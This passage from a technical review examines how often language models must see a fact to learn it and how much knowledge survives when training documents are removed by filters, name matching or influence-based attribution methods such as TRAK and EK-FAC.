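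If the rule held indefinitely, the gain would disappear after about 90 billion tokens. Chang, Park and colleagues call this interval the "learnability threshold" and conclude that a fact that recurs less often never accumulates enough probability for the model to produce it, however long training lasts. This would explain why models fail on rare facts. But the researchers followed the decay for only about 6 billion tokens, roughly a fifteenth of the estimated threshold. The estimate also depends heavily on how the model is trained, and fell to about 3 billion tokens when they cut the amount of text per training step by a factor of 16.

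They also measured only probabilities, not written answers. A model that writes its most likely answer will get a fact wrong until the correct answer becomes more likely than every other answer. Several exposures could therefore steadily raise the correct answer's probability without changing the score on a free-response test, and one more exposure could then change the score all at once.

#### Exact copies and paraphrases

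Identical passages produced larger jumps than reworded ones on every kind of test sentence, but the extra gain faded, and by the last measurement the two groups had improved by similar amounts. With reworded passages, the model did nearly as well on new phrasings as on the original sentences.

Chang, Park and colleagues take this as evidence that models forget repeated text faster, but the evidence is mixed. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, *a* on reworded sentences was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.23 with paraphrases. At 1.5 trillion tokens it was 0.21 for both, and in runs with less text per step the paraphrases often faded as fast as the copies or faster. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment found that paraphrases help a model answer differently worded questions, and that benefit is better established than any benefit for retention.

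### Varying the number of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Throughout pretraining, they inserted passages, invented biographies and exam questions between 0 and 256 times each. They randomly assigned the number of copies of each text, so texts with 4 copies and texts with 64 should be otherwise similar on average. They first removed 7,540 matching documents already in the corpus, because these would have made the counts inaccurate.

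All the copy numbers were compared within one model, so differences between training runs can't explain the differences between copy numbers. The texts with zero copies also provide a baseline. This baseline is better than one from a model trained without any insertions, because the model with insertions had learned the style of the biographies and gave higher probability even to biographies that weren't in its training data.

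In one test, they measured how the effect grows with the number of copies by comparing the model's loss on inserted and never-inserted texts. The figures below, all for models trained on 500 billion tokens, give the chance that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random never-inserted one. A value of 0.5 means that the losses give no sign that the model was trained on the inserted texts, and 1 means that every inserted text has a lower loss than every never-inserted one.

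| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Exam questions, 1B model | Exam questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy has almost no effect, 64 copies are enough for the larger model, and most of the change happens in between. This is much more abrupt than the BLOOM result, where accuracy kept rising across a thousandfold range. Both results could hold if each fact is learned abruptly but at a different number of documents, because averaging many steep curves gives a gentle slope. The table also measures familiarity with wording, which a model can have without being able to answer a question.

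Recall depended heavily on the prompt. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Recall also varied by detail. Given the name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time even after many copies, while they nearly always got most other details right. The number of documents a model needs to learn a fact therefore depends on the prompt and the detail, even when the details appear in the same documents.

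Paraphrasing again helped on the harder test. When Wei and colleagues reworded the biographies each time, the 8-billion-parameter model at high copy numbers became better at picking details from the name alone, but its accuracy with nearly the whole biography in the prompt fell from 100 to 89 percent. The smaller model couldn't write out details it had read only in paraphrase. After training on reworded exam questions, both models scored at chance on the originals.

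Two other results show that a leftover text can raise test scores when it closely matches the test. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a PopQA question with its answer raised accuracy on such questions. In a set of language exercises, many items shared a first sentence and differed only in the question that followed. Models trained with some of these items inserted into their data got more than half of the never-inserted items right, while models trained without insertions got almost none. The researchers' check for duplicates missed these near-copies, and a filter could miss them just as easily.

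#### Spacing and position

The number of copies matters relative to the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues found that, on nearly all tests, models memorised the same texts less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did not retain texts to the end of the run if they were inserted only in the first quarter. Models remembered texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run.

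This fits the decay that Chang, Park and colleagues measured. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 500 billion tokens, they estimated that the gain from identical copies would vanish after roughly 40 billion more tokens. The Hubble model was trained on another 75 billion after its last insertion. In the table above, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens is one every 31 billion on average, and with that spacing the 1-billion-parameter model had begun to recognise the biographies, but not reliably. The agreement could be partly luck, because the models and the amount of text per step differed.

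### An example of incomplete removal

The BLOOM figures give a rough idea of what a leaky filter would achieve. Between 10 and 10,000 documents, accuracy rises by about 30 points over three tenfold increases. If the rise is even, each tenfold increase adds 10 points:

*accuracy in percent ≈ 15 + 10 × log₁₀(number of documents)*

A filter with 90 percent recall leaves a tenth of the documents, which takes away one tenfold step. For a fact with 10,000 matched documents:

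| Filter recall | Documents left | Implied accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 55% | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 45% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 35% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25% | 30 |

By this estimate, a model would still answer 35 percent of such questions correctly after a filter removed 99 percent of the relevant documents, down from 55 percent. If the floor were zero, 64 percent of the accuracy above it would survive. With a floor of 15 percent, 50 percent would survive. The BLOOM results don't show what the floor is, because the researchers dropped questions with no matched documents. The fitted line can't be extended to complete removal either, because the formula has no value at zero documents.

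The more common a fact is, the higher the recall a filter needs to remove it. To leave 10 documents, the filter must catch 90 percent of 100, 99.9 percent of 10,000, or 99.99 percent of 100,000. Common facts are therefore the hardest to remove, but removing them successfully produces a large drop in the model's score. The drop is smaller for rare facts, which are easy to remove. A group of facts with 10 documents each scores 25 percent before filtering, so perfect removal can lower its score by at most 25 points.

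#### Reading differences between questions as effects of removal

The example assumes that a model learns a fact cut from 10,000 documents to 100 as well as it learns a fact that only ever had 100. The BLOOM figures don't test this, because they compare different facts in the same model rather than the same fact before and after removal. Kandpal and colleagues partly tested it by retraining a model, and found that accuracy on facts with many supporting documents fell when those documents were removed.

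The loss is likely to be smaller than in the example. After the documents supporting a fact about a famous subject are removed, the subject still appears in many others, and that text can hint at the answer. A fact that was always rare usually has no such related text.

The loss could also be larger, depending on which documents the filter misses. A hundred varied articles that name both entities would probably preserve the fact better than a hundred copies of one page, or a hundred passages that say "the poet" and "his native city" instead of the names.

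The straight line is least reliable when only a few documents are left. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, 10,000 evenly spaced documents are 50 million tokens apart, 100 are 5 billion apart, and 10 are 50 billion apart. If the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's estimated threshold of 90 billion tokens is right, a fact with fewer than about six documents would fade between exposures, and accuracy would drop to its floor instead of declining by another 10 points per tenfold cut. In a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, the same threshold would be about 45 documents. A few leftover documents would therefore matter less in a large corpus than in a small one, unless some of them came near the end of training.

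## Retraining without documents found by name matching

The estimate of what a leaky filter leaves behind came from comparing common facts with rare ones. Retraining lets researchers compare the same facts with and without their documents, and the simplest way to find those documents is to match names. Researchers have used name matching to remove whole documents, single sentences, every sentence that mentions a subject, and every name in a corpus. Much of the difference between their results comes from what they removed.

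### Deleting whole documents

Kandpal and colleagues grouped TriviaQA questions into bands by how many C4 documents matched them, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. They drew 100 questions from each band and deleted every document that matched any of them, about 30 percent of C4. Then they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch with one pass over the remaining text, just as they had trained the baseline model with one pass over all of C4.

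The retrained model was much less accurate than the baseline on questions that originally had many matched documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. Kandpal and colleagues show the differences only in a graph, with no accuracy figures for either model, so their results don't give the share of knowledge that survived.

The difference in accuracy between the baseline and the retrained model grows with the number of matched documents, but this doesn't show that each extra document helps. The retraining data left out all of a question's matched documents, whether there were 20 or 200,000. If the retrained model had scored zero on every question, the difference would equal the baseline's accuracy, which also rises with the document count.

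The experiment is more useful as evidence against a rival explanation, that common facts are easier for reasons unrelated to how often they appear in the training data. Their subjects might have simpler names, for instance, or their answers might be easier to guess. Deleting documents changes neither, so if this explanation were right, the retrained model should have kept most of its accuracy on the common facts, but it did clearly worse on them.

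#### The shorter training run

The retrained model was trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which could produce a similar pattern on its own. A generally weaker model can lose more accuracy on questions that the baseline answers well, and those are the questions with many documents. The pattern across the bands therefore can't separate the effect of removing documents from the effect of shorter training, so the argument has to rest on the size of the drop.

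The shorter run probably explains only a little of the drop in accuracy. Removing 30 percent of a corpus at random would leave each fact with 70 percent of its documents, which would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points on BLOOM's curve of accuracy against document count. Kandpal and colleagues also conclude that even a fivefold increase in data usually improves accuracy only slightly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked factual recall across OLMo checkpoints and found that recall in English levelled off early, when the model had already learned many common facts. A model that stops at 70 percent of the full run should therefore have learned most of the common facts that remain in its corpus.

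All of this is indirect, and nothing in the paper's appendices controls for the shorter run. They extend the document-count curves to other models and questions and compare ways of counting documents. A direct check would have been cheap, because both models already existed. The researchers could have tested them on other TriviaQA questions from the same bands, whose documents they had not set out to delete:

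*effect of removal = accuracy drop on targeted questions − accuracy drop on untargeted questions in the same band*

The deletion covered almost a third of the corpus, so it would also have removed some documents relevant to the untargeted questions. The result would then understate the effect of removal.

Most of the lost training could probably have been avoided. Questions with up to 100,000 matching documents each account for at most 11 million deletions, or 3 percent of the 365 million documents in C4. Even if those documents were three times the average length, they would hold only 9 percent of the text. Most of the deleted text must therefore have matched questions with more than 100,000 documents each. Leaving out those questions would have made the two runs nearly equal in length, while still allowing tests on questions with tens of thousands of documents.

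#### Errors in the matching

Many TriviaQA questions mention several entities, and the matching rule uses only the one that shares the most documents with the answer. One question asks which New York building a particular architect designed, and the rule would probably pair the answer, the Chrysler Building, with New York. It would then delete pages about the building that never mention the architect, and keep any page that names the architect and the building but not the city.

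Name matching also misses documents that give only an alternative answer. TriviaQA accepts both "Florence" and "Italy" as Dante's birthplace, but the matching searched only for "Florence". A page that says Dante was born in Italy, without naming the city, would stay in the corpus and teach the model an answer that the test counts as correct.

These errors have opposite effects on the result. Missed pages let the retrained model keep knowledge that complete removal would have eliminated, while needless deletions deprive it of related text and training time. Only a third of the documents checked by hand contained the answer, so many deletions were probably needless. But the check covered one document per question, and most of the deleted text came from the most common questions, where the proportion may be different.

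A corpus that combines several sources also needs filtering in all of them. Kandpal and colleagues counted the matched documents for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found that the rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact well covered in one corpus is usually well covered in the others, so removing the documents about it from one source would leave plenty elsewhere.

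### Deleting sentences

Oji and colleagues compared several units of removal on the same facts. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text, so every result reflects the model's knowledge in Persian after training on 187 billion tokens of English. They also mixed in about 12 percent more text from the English model's original training data to keep it from forgetting.

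The test covered 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, birthplaces and occupations. Of these, 386 were about subjects known around the world and 114 were about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. A language model proposed the facts, and a native Persian speaker checked them and replaced the unsuitable ones.

The researchers chose facts about subjects that a model would have had many chances to learn. The typical subject appears 35,000 to 40,000 times in the Persian corpus. The researchers left out the most common subjects because deleting every sentence about Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have removed about 6 percent of all tokens. They also avoided using the same subject for many different facts.

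Their matching catches some text that Kandpal and colleagues' method misses. They listed the forms of each person's name, since an article usually gives the full name once and a shorter one afterwards. They also listed every correct answer. Stephen Hawking, for example, worked in both cosmology and physics, so a filter that looked only for "cosmology" would leave in the sentences that connect him with physics.

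A model can use what it reads about an entity under one name to answer a question that uses another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model, was more closely related to an entity's total number of mentions than to the number under the name in the question. A filter that matches only one name therefore leaves text in the training data that can help the model answer.

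Oji and colleagues trained one model on the full Persian corpus and four on altered versions of it. The table gives each model's accuracy in Persian on questions whose wrong answers were close to the truth. The baseline is 26.0 percent, the English model's score before it was trained on any Persian.

| Change to the Persian corpus | Tokens removed | Accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% | 100% |
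| Random sentences deleted | 7.79% | 47.2% | 103% |
| Sentences naming subject and object deleted | 0.61% | 40.0% | 68% |
| All sentences naming the subject deleted | 8.50% | 32.4% | 31% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 10% |

Random deletion had no measurable effect, since the 0.6-point gain amounts to 3 facts out of 500. Losing about 8 percent of the text therefore doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 14.2 points when the researchers deleted a similar amount of text about the subjects. The models' English accuracy on the same facts also stayed within 2 points of the full-corpus model's, which is further evidence that none of the deletions weakened the models overall. These results don't settle the question about Kandpal and colleagues' model, which lost almost four times as large a share of its corpus.

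#### Why so much survives when only sentences go

Deleting every sentence that names both the subject and the object left 68 percent of the knowledge in place. The deleted sentences were still much more informative than the average sentence about the subjects. They made up only 7 percent of the text that the broader deletion removed, but losing them caused 46 percent of the drop in accuracy.

A fact can easily be spread over two sentences, as in this invented passage: "Dante wrote his great poem in exile. He never returned to Florence, the city of his birth." The filter keeps both sentences because the first names only Dante and the second only Florence, so the fact that Dante was born in Florence stays in the corpus. Gottesman and colleagues found many pronouns and descriptions in Wikipedia, which shows that this is a normal way to write about people.

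Oji and colleagues support this explanation with results on the facts that each model got wrong in English. On these facts, the full-corpus model scored 32.1 percent in Persian. The model trained without the two-name sentences scored 30.1, the same as the random-removal control, so deleting those sentences had no detectable effect here. Deleting all sentences that name the subject lowered the score to 24.4, about the same as the English-only model's 24.1.

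The information must therefore have come from other Persian sentences that mention the subject. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences may have stated the fact together with a neighbouring sentence. The scores would also fit if the sentences only helped the model rule out wrong answers, for example by making clear that a person was a scientist.

#### Deleting every mention of the subject

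When the researchers deleted every sentence that names the subject, the surviving share fell to 31 percent. Part of that share may come from English text about many of these subjects, which the model was trained on before any Persian. On facts it also got right in English, the model scored 39.9 percent in Persian, compared with 27.5 percent for the English-only model. On the rest, it scored at the floor.

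The loss was largest for subjects that are common in Persian, which resembles Kandpal and colleagues' finding. For subjects that appear 100,000 to 1 million times in the Persian corpus, the full-corpus model was correct on 73 percent of the facts that the models got right in English. The model trained without the subjects was correct on 49 percent.

The averages over 500 facts combine kinds of fact with very different results. For questions about which country a city is the capital of, accuracy fell from 96 to 48 percent after subject removal. For the continent a country belongs to, it fell from 92 to 52 percent. For occupations, software developers and languages spoken, it fell by 4 to 20 points, to between 40 and 48 percent.

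Scores on places of death did not drop, because the full-corpus model already scored near or below the floor. It had never learned these facts, so removing the documents could have no effect, and including these facts in the average makes the overall drop smaller. With only 25 facts of each kind, one answer changes a score by 4 points, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

#### Replacing sentences with neutral ones

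Deleting every mention of a subject also removes its Persian spelling from the training data, so the model might fail a question because it doesn't recognise the name. To separate this problem from missing facts, Oji and colleagues wrote 100 neutral sentences for each type of entity, such as people or cities. Each sentence had to be true of every subject of that type and avoid words related to the facts in the test. They replaced the deleted sentences with randomly chosen neutral ones, filling in the subject's name.

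With the names restored, accuracy fell further, from 32.4 to 28.0 percent, though it should have risen if unfamiliar spelling was the problem. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repeated sentences gave the model a shallow idea of each subject that weakened what it already knew, or that so much repetition made the model worse.

However, the result depends on the form of the test. In the main test, the model compares complete statements. Oji and colleagues also ran a version with questions and answers, where the model trained on neutral sentences scored 31.1 percent and the one trained without the subjects scored 28.2 percent. The surviving shares below use the matching floor for each version. The figures for questions are average accuracies over five wordings, while for statements the scores from five wordings are combined before an answer is picked.

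| Change to the Persian corpus | Statements, close wrong answers | Statements, random wrong answers | Questions, close wrong answers | Questions, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences deleted | 103% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Subject and object sentences deleted | 68% | 75% | 64% | 75% |
| All subject sentences deleted | 31% | 36% | 32% | 53% |
| Subject sentences replaced | 10% | 13% | 56% | 79% |

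The finding that most knowledge survives the deletion of two-name sentences holds in all four versions. The result for neutral sentences ranges from 10 to 79 percent, which is too wide a range to measure knowledge. This may be because the neutral sentences are also statements. A model trained on the same 100 statements about hundreds of names may predict one of those statements whenever a statement begins with one of those names, and give unreliable probabilities to anything else. This would not happen with questions, and having seen the name would help the model.

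This comparison shows that replacement text can change test scores by more than removing the original documents did, which is a risk for any study that replaces the documents it removes. Whether knowing a name's spelling helps is still unclear from these results.

### Replacing every name in the corpus

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took name matching to its extreme by removing names from whole corpora instead of choosing target facts. They used name-recognition software to replace the names of people, places, organisations, products and events, and the titles of works, with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept dates and numbers. A name received the same placeholder throughout one document but not across documents, so a model could follow who did what within a text without connecting it to other documents.

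The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the text with placeholders, with the same design and amount of training. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. Because these runs were short, the researchers then trained each model further on sample questions for every test.

When the models had to answer from memory, those trained on placeholders got almost nothing right. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, accuracy on LAMA, a test of completing factual statements, fell from 33.8 to 3.7 percent. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it fell from 27.5 to 1.9 percent when the models couldn't see the paragraphs.

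The researchers also varied the treatment for a model of the same size trained on 2.5 billion tokens. In the table, recall is the average score on LAMA and SQuAD without context, and commonsense is the average score on three tests of everyday reasoning.

| Training text | Recall | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1% | 55.6% |
| Random tokens masked | 28.7% | 56.2% |
| Half of recognised names replaced | 20.9% | 55.9% |
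| Three quarters replaced | 9.0% | 58.4% |
| All replaced | 2.9% | 60.8% |
| Original, then further training with all names replaced | 28.5% | 58.9% |

Masking random tokens at the same rate lowered recall by 5.4 points, while replacing names lowered it by 31.2. Like random sentence deletion in the Persian experiment, this control suggests that which text the researchers removed mattered much more than how much they removed. The last row confirms that a model keeps most of what it has already learned when only its later training text lacks the names.

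#### Whether the knowledge is missing or the question is unanswerable

The fall to 2.9 percent is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it looks, because in the usual procedure Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions. A question about where PERSON467 was born doesn't identify the person, so a model would fail it even if it had learned the birthplace of every person in the corpus.

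The intermediate results raise the same concern. Recall falls almost in proportion to the share of names replaced. The model keeps 61 percent of its recall when half the names are replaced and 26 percent when three quarters are. Masking the test questions at those rates would produce roughly this pattern in a model that had forgotten nothing. The document-count curve suggests a much gentler decline, because a model that loses half the documents about a fact should still know it nearly as well.

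Some evidence suggests that the questions did not hide the names. Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9 percent for a version with real names in the questions, although they discuss that version only for tests that supply context. The model trained first on the original text and then on placeholders scored 28.5 percent, which would have been unlikely if the questions had hidden the names. Cohen and colleagues don't make clear which form of question each recall test used. A test with real names throughout, alongside a measured floor, would resolve this.

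Knowledge loss is still the more likely explanation for much of the fall, because the models saw few names they could attach facts to. Judging by a manual check of 50 documents, the software missed 10 to 13 percent of names. If misses were independent, both names in a fact would remain visible in only 1 to 2 percent of the documents that mention them, or 10 to 17 documents out of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues say the missed names are more often rare ones, so well-known facts would keep a smaller share of their documents.

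#### Other abilities

The models trained on placeholders could still read and reason, and they did better than their partners on tests that supply the relevant text. In the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the placeholder model had an accuracy of 59.8 percent on SQuAD with its paragraphs, compared with 55.9 percent for its partner. On FEVER, where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, it scored 94.7 and its partner scored 86.9.

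Removing the documents left general language ability about the same. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4 percent when trained with the documents and 65.8 percent when trained without them. The largest drop, from 61.2 to 58.8 percent, was on a task about the meanings of words in context.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model relying more on the supplied text, since it has no memory of the facts. Placeholders may also make the tests easier, because they mark which words are names and let the model give a person's name by copying one token instead of producing several. When the researchers put the real names back into the FEVER test, the score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, so the placeholders probably accounted for part of the gain on that test. Commonsense scores hardly changed.

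The exact sizes of the gains deserve some caution because the published figures don't always agree. For the 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the individual scores on four tests with context average 50.6 and 55.6 percent, but the stated averages are 43.1 and 48.1, though the gain is 5 points either way. Whether removal damages a model in general doesn't depend on the exact gains, because replacing every recognised name did no obvious harm to reading or commonsense reasoning in models of this size.

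### How the unit decides the answer

In the earlier passage, one sentence names Dante and the next says that he never returned to Florence, the city of his birth. A filter that deletes sentences containing both names keeps the whole passage. A filter that deletes documents containing both names removes it, along with every long page that mentions the two for unrelated reasons. A filter that deletes every sentence naming Dante leaves the sentence about Florence but removes the name that identifies whose birth it describes.

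This explains why removing every mention works so well even though it leaves many statements of fact in the corpus. Removing the mentions breaks the connection between the name in the question and the text that would answer it. The names in the test must therefore match the names in the deleted text very closely, since one unlisted nickname is enough to restore the connection.

The choice of unit also changes what the experiment tests. Deleting sentences that contain both names tests whether a model needs to see the names together in one sentence, and deleting documents that contain both tests whether it needs to see them in the same document. Deleting every mention tests whether a model can know things about a name it has never read. For a model trained from scratch, the answer is almost certainly no, because it could only guess from the name's spelling or learn from text that uses a name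 missing from the search list.

A model that has never read the names is therefore more useful as a floor than as a test of what survives. Oji and colleagues' subject-removal model is fluent in Persian, has the same English background as the others, and has read almost nothing in Persian about the subjects. If its 32.4 percent replaces the English-only score as the floor, the surviving share after deleting two-name sentences changes from 68 percent to:

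*(40.0 − 32.4) ÷ (46.6 − 32.4) = 54 percent*

The other three versions of the test give 61, 46 and 46 percent. About half of what the model learned about these facts from Persian text therefore survived the removal of every sentence the filter recognised as naming both subject and object. This is a better estimate than 68 percent because it excludes English knowledge and skilled guessing.

Deleting larger units removes more text, though the published percentages aren't directly comparable. Kandpal and colleagues lost 30 percent of their corpus mainly because they included the most common questions, while Oji and colleagues excluded the most common subjects. For the Persian facts, deleting sentences containing both names removed about 0.7 million tokens per fact, and deleting all mentions removed about 12 million per subject. Removing every mention of a country or a large company would delete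 so much text about politics, business and geography that the model would differ from the baseline in many other ways.

When a corpus may state a fact across several sentences, removing whole documents is the most informative test, and it still leaves the model other text about the subject. Kandpal and colleagues removed whole documents but did not control for the lost text. Oji and colleagues included that control in their Persian experiment but did not remove whole documents. Adding whole-document removal to that experiment would show how much of the half of the knowledge that survived came from neighbouring sentences and how much came from documents that never mention the answer.

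## Retraining without documents found by attribution methods

In the Persian experiment, about half of what the model had learned survived when sentences containing two names were deleted, so other text must have helped. Researchers can use attribution methods to search for such text without describing it in advance. Retraining without the text these methods identify is the real test of whether they found the right text, but few researchers have run that test for factual knowledge.

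### Computing an influence score

Most attribution methods for language models build on the influence function, a formula from statistics. The calculation begins with the gradient of the model's loss on the correct answer to a test question, which is a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The same calculation for a training document produces a second list. If the two lists agree, a parameter change that makes the document easier to predict also makes the answer more likely. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products measures this agreement.

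The last step corrects for curvature, which is how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus bends as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the corpus keeps a parameter close to its current value, and removing one document would hardly shift it. The full formula is:

*score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(d)*

Here d is the training document, q is the test question with its correct answer, and L is the loss. ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the model's final parameters, and ᵀ means multiplying entry by entry and summing the results. H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures for every pair of parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, corresponds to dividing by the curvature.

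In an invented model with two parameters, the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer, (4, 0) for document A and (0, 3) for document B. Without the curvature correction, A scores 2 × 4 = 8 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the corrected scores are 8 / 8 = 1 for A and 3 / 1 = 3 for B, so B ranks higher.

The score is a claim about removal. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the gradients of all N documents cancel out. Taking d away upsets this balance, the parameters settle at a slightly different point, and the loss on the question changes by roughly this amount:

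*loss on q without d − loss on q with d ≈ score(d, q) ÷ N*

A positive score means that removing the document should make the correct answer less likely.

For a model with 300 million parameters, H has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store, so every practical method simplifies the calculation. The crudest method leaves out H and uses only the gradient product. EK-FAC approximates H one layer at a time. TRAK, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the trained model as linear, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the scores from a few models. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on the C4 corpus, also rescales every gradient to the same length, because long documents with large gradients would otherwise fill the top of every ranking. After this rescaling, the score can rank documents but no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

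The assumptions behind the formula rarely hold. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that researchers seldom train neural networks until the loss stops falling, and that the usual fixes to H make the score estimate something other than the effect of removal. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret the score more modestly, as how strongly the trained model responds when a sentence gets slightly more weight. If that is all it measures, a high score gives researchers a reason to try removing a document but doesn't predict what removing it will do.

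### Retraining checks on facts

The usual test set for tracing facts is FTRACE, from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. The researchers took a pretrained model, found facts it got wrong, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sentences that state them. Labels on each sentence list the facts it states, so the supporting documents are known. The version with real facts has 31,479 test questions and about 1.56 million training examples, each a Wikipedia sentence with one name blanked out. A question has 83 supporting examples on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately.

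Keyword search found supporting examples better than the attribution methods did. *TRAK* (2023) also reports that keyword search outperformed its own method. On a scale where 1 means a supporting example always ranks first, keyword search scored 0.77, TRAK scored 0.42, and an older gradient method called TracIn scored 0.09.

TRAK's developers retrained a model to check whether the test was measuring the right thing. They picked 50 facts that mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, had learned during fine-tuning. They then deleted examples chosen in three ways, each time fine-tuning the pretrained model again on the remaining examples. Deleting the 17,914 examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 34 percent. Deleting 18,146 examples found by keyword search lowered it by 10 percent, and deleting all 10,780 examples labelled as stating the facts lowered it by only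 12 percent.

This became the standard evidence that the documents a model depends on for a fact can differ from the ones that state it. But the comparison was flawed because the developers measured each drop from 100 percent, having selected only facts that the original model got right. Another model trained on the same data would miss some of those facts by chance, even with nothing removed.

#### A repeat with a control

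In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a new set of 50 facts and included the missing control, fine-tuning mT5-small eight times on the complete data. These models averaged 86 percent on the facts. If TRAK's models had a similar shortfall of 14 points, it would account for all of the 10 and 12 percent drops and reduce the 34 percent drop to about 20 percent.

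Yu and colleagues also tried a change to the score. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks to nothing, so a document gets almost no credit for a statement that the model has learned well. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p ÷ (1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the shrinking factor:

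*gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]*

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the new one.

The table gives their results after deleting 11,522 examples, which is how many examples state at least one of the 50 facts. Drops are in percentage points below the control. The last column covers other facts of the same kinds, such as other birthplaces.

| How the researchers chose examples to delete | Share of supporting examples deleted | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kinds |
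|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original score | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds score | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, original score | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds score | 27% | 44 | 15 |
| Gradient product, original score | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient product, log-odds score | 17% | 22 | 8 |
| Keyword search | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Labels (every example that states a fact) | 100% | 9 | 1 |

Deleting examples by the original TRAK score did no better than deleting the labelled examples. Yu and colleagues deleted fewer examples than TRAK's developers and computed the score from one model instead of averaging ten. Their 8-point result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the earlier result depends on details of the method. The broader finding holds up well, because with the log-odds score, deleting the examples TRAK selected removed only a quarter of the supporting examples and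 still did over four times as much damage as deleting all of them.

#### Why the supporting examples mattered so little

Models trained without any of the labelled examples still answered about 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 86 percent for the control. If a model without the relevant knowledge would score zero, about 90 percent of the control's knowledge would have survived. This does not show that models can learn most facts without reading them.

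The researchers fine-tuned these models from a pretrained model without removing anything from its pretraining corpus. They counted a fact as new if the pretrained model's top answer was wrong. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* acknowledges that the right answer may have ranked just below it. If so, fine-tuning might have taught the model little more than how to answer this kind of question, which sentences about other people's birthplaces would teach nearly as well.

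*TRAK* offers other explanations. The labels may contain errors. A model could work out which country has the largest pyramid by combining "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", although neither sentence counts as supporting the answer. It could also infer from a pattern, such as someone from Bulgaria being a Bulgarian, that someone from Korea is a Korean. All of these could contribute, and the experiments don't separate their effects from that of pretraining.

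The retraining checks above used only FTRACE's real facts. FTRACE also has an artificial version with 5,000 invented entities connected at random, so the model can't have seen the facts before or infer them from others. If deleting every supporting example from this version brought accuracy down to chance, prior knowledge or inference would explain the large share that survived for real facts. If accuracy stayed above chance, the labels or the test would be flawed.

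#### Why the highest-ranked examples mattered more

Part of the drop from removing documents found by attribution methods comes from the model getting worse at a whole kind of question. Yu and colleagues found that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answers for a relation. But after subtracting the drop on other facts of the same kinds, removing the examples chosen by the log-odds versions of TRAK and EK-FAC still lowered scores on the 50 facts by 28 and 29 points, compared with 8 for removing the labelled examples.

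The leftover effect may not be specific to the facts either. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the influential sentences for their Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities. Deleting many sentences that name Florence would make a model less likely to answer "Florence" to any question, including the one about Dante. Testing the model on other questions with the same answers would show how much of the 28 or 29 points comes from this. The experiment shows that attribution finds text the answers depend on, but not that the model learned the particular facts from that text.

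The planted errors in *DATE-LM* avoid some of these problems, because a model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining. After retraining, the errors appeared less often when an attribution method had chosen which examples to delete than when a simpler baseline had. This supports attribution methods, but a false answer planted in a few examples is much easier to remove than a fact stated on many web pages.

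### Why the effects of single documents do not add up

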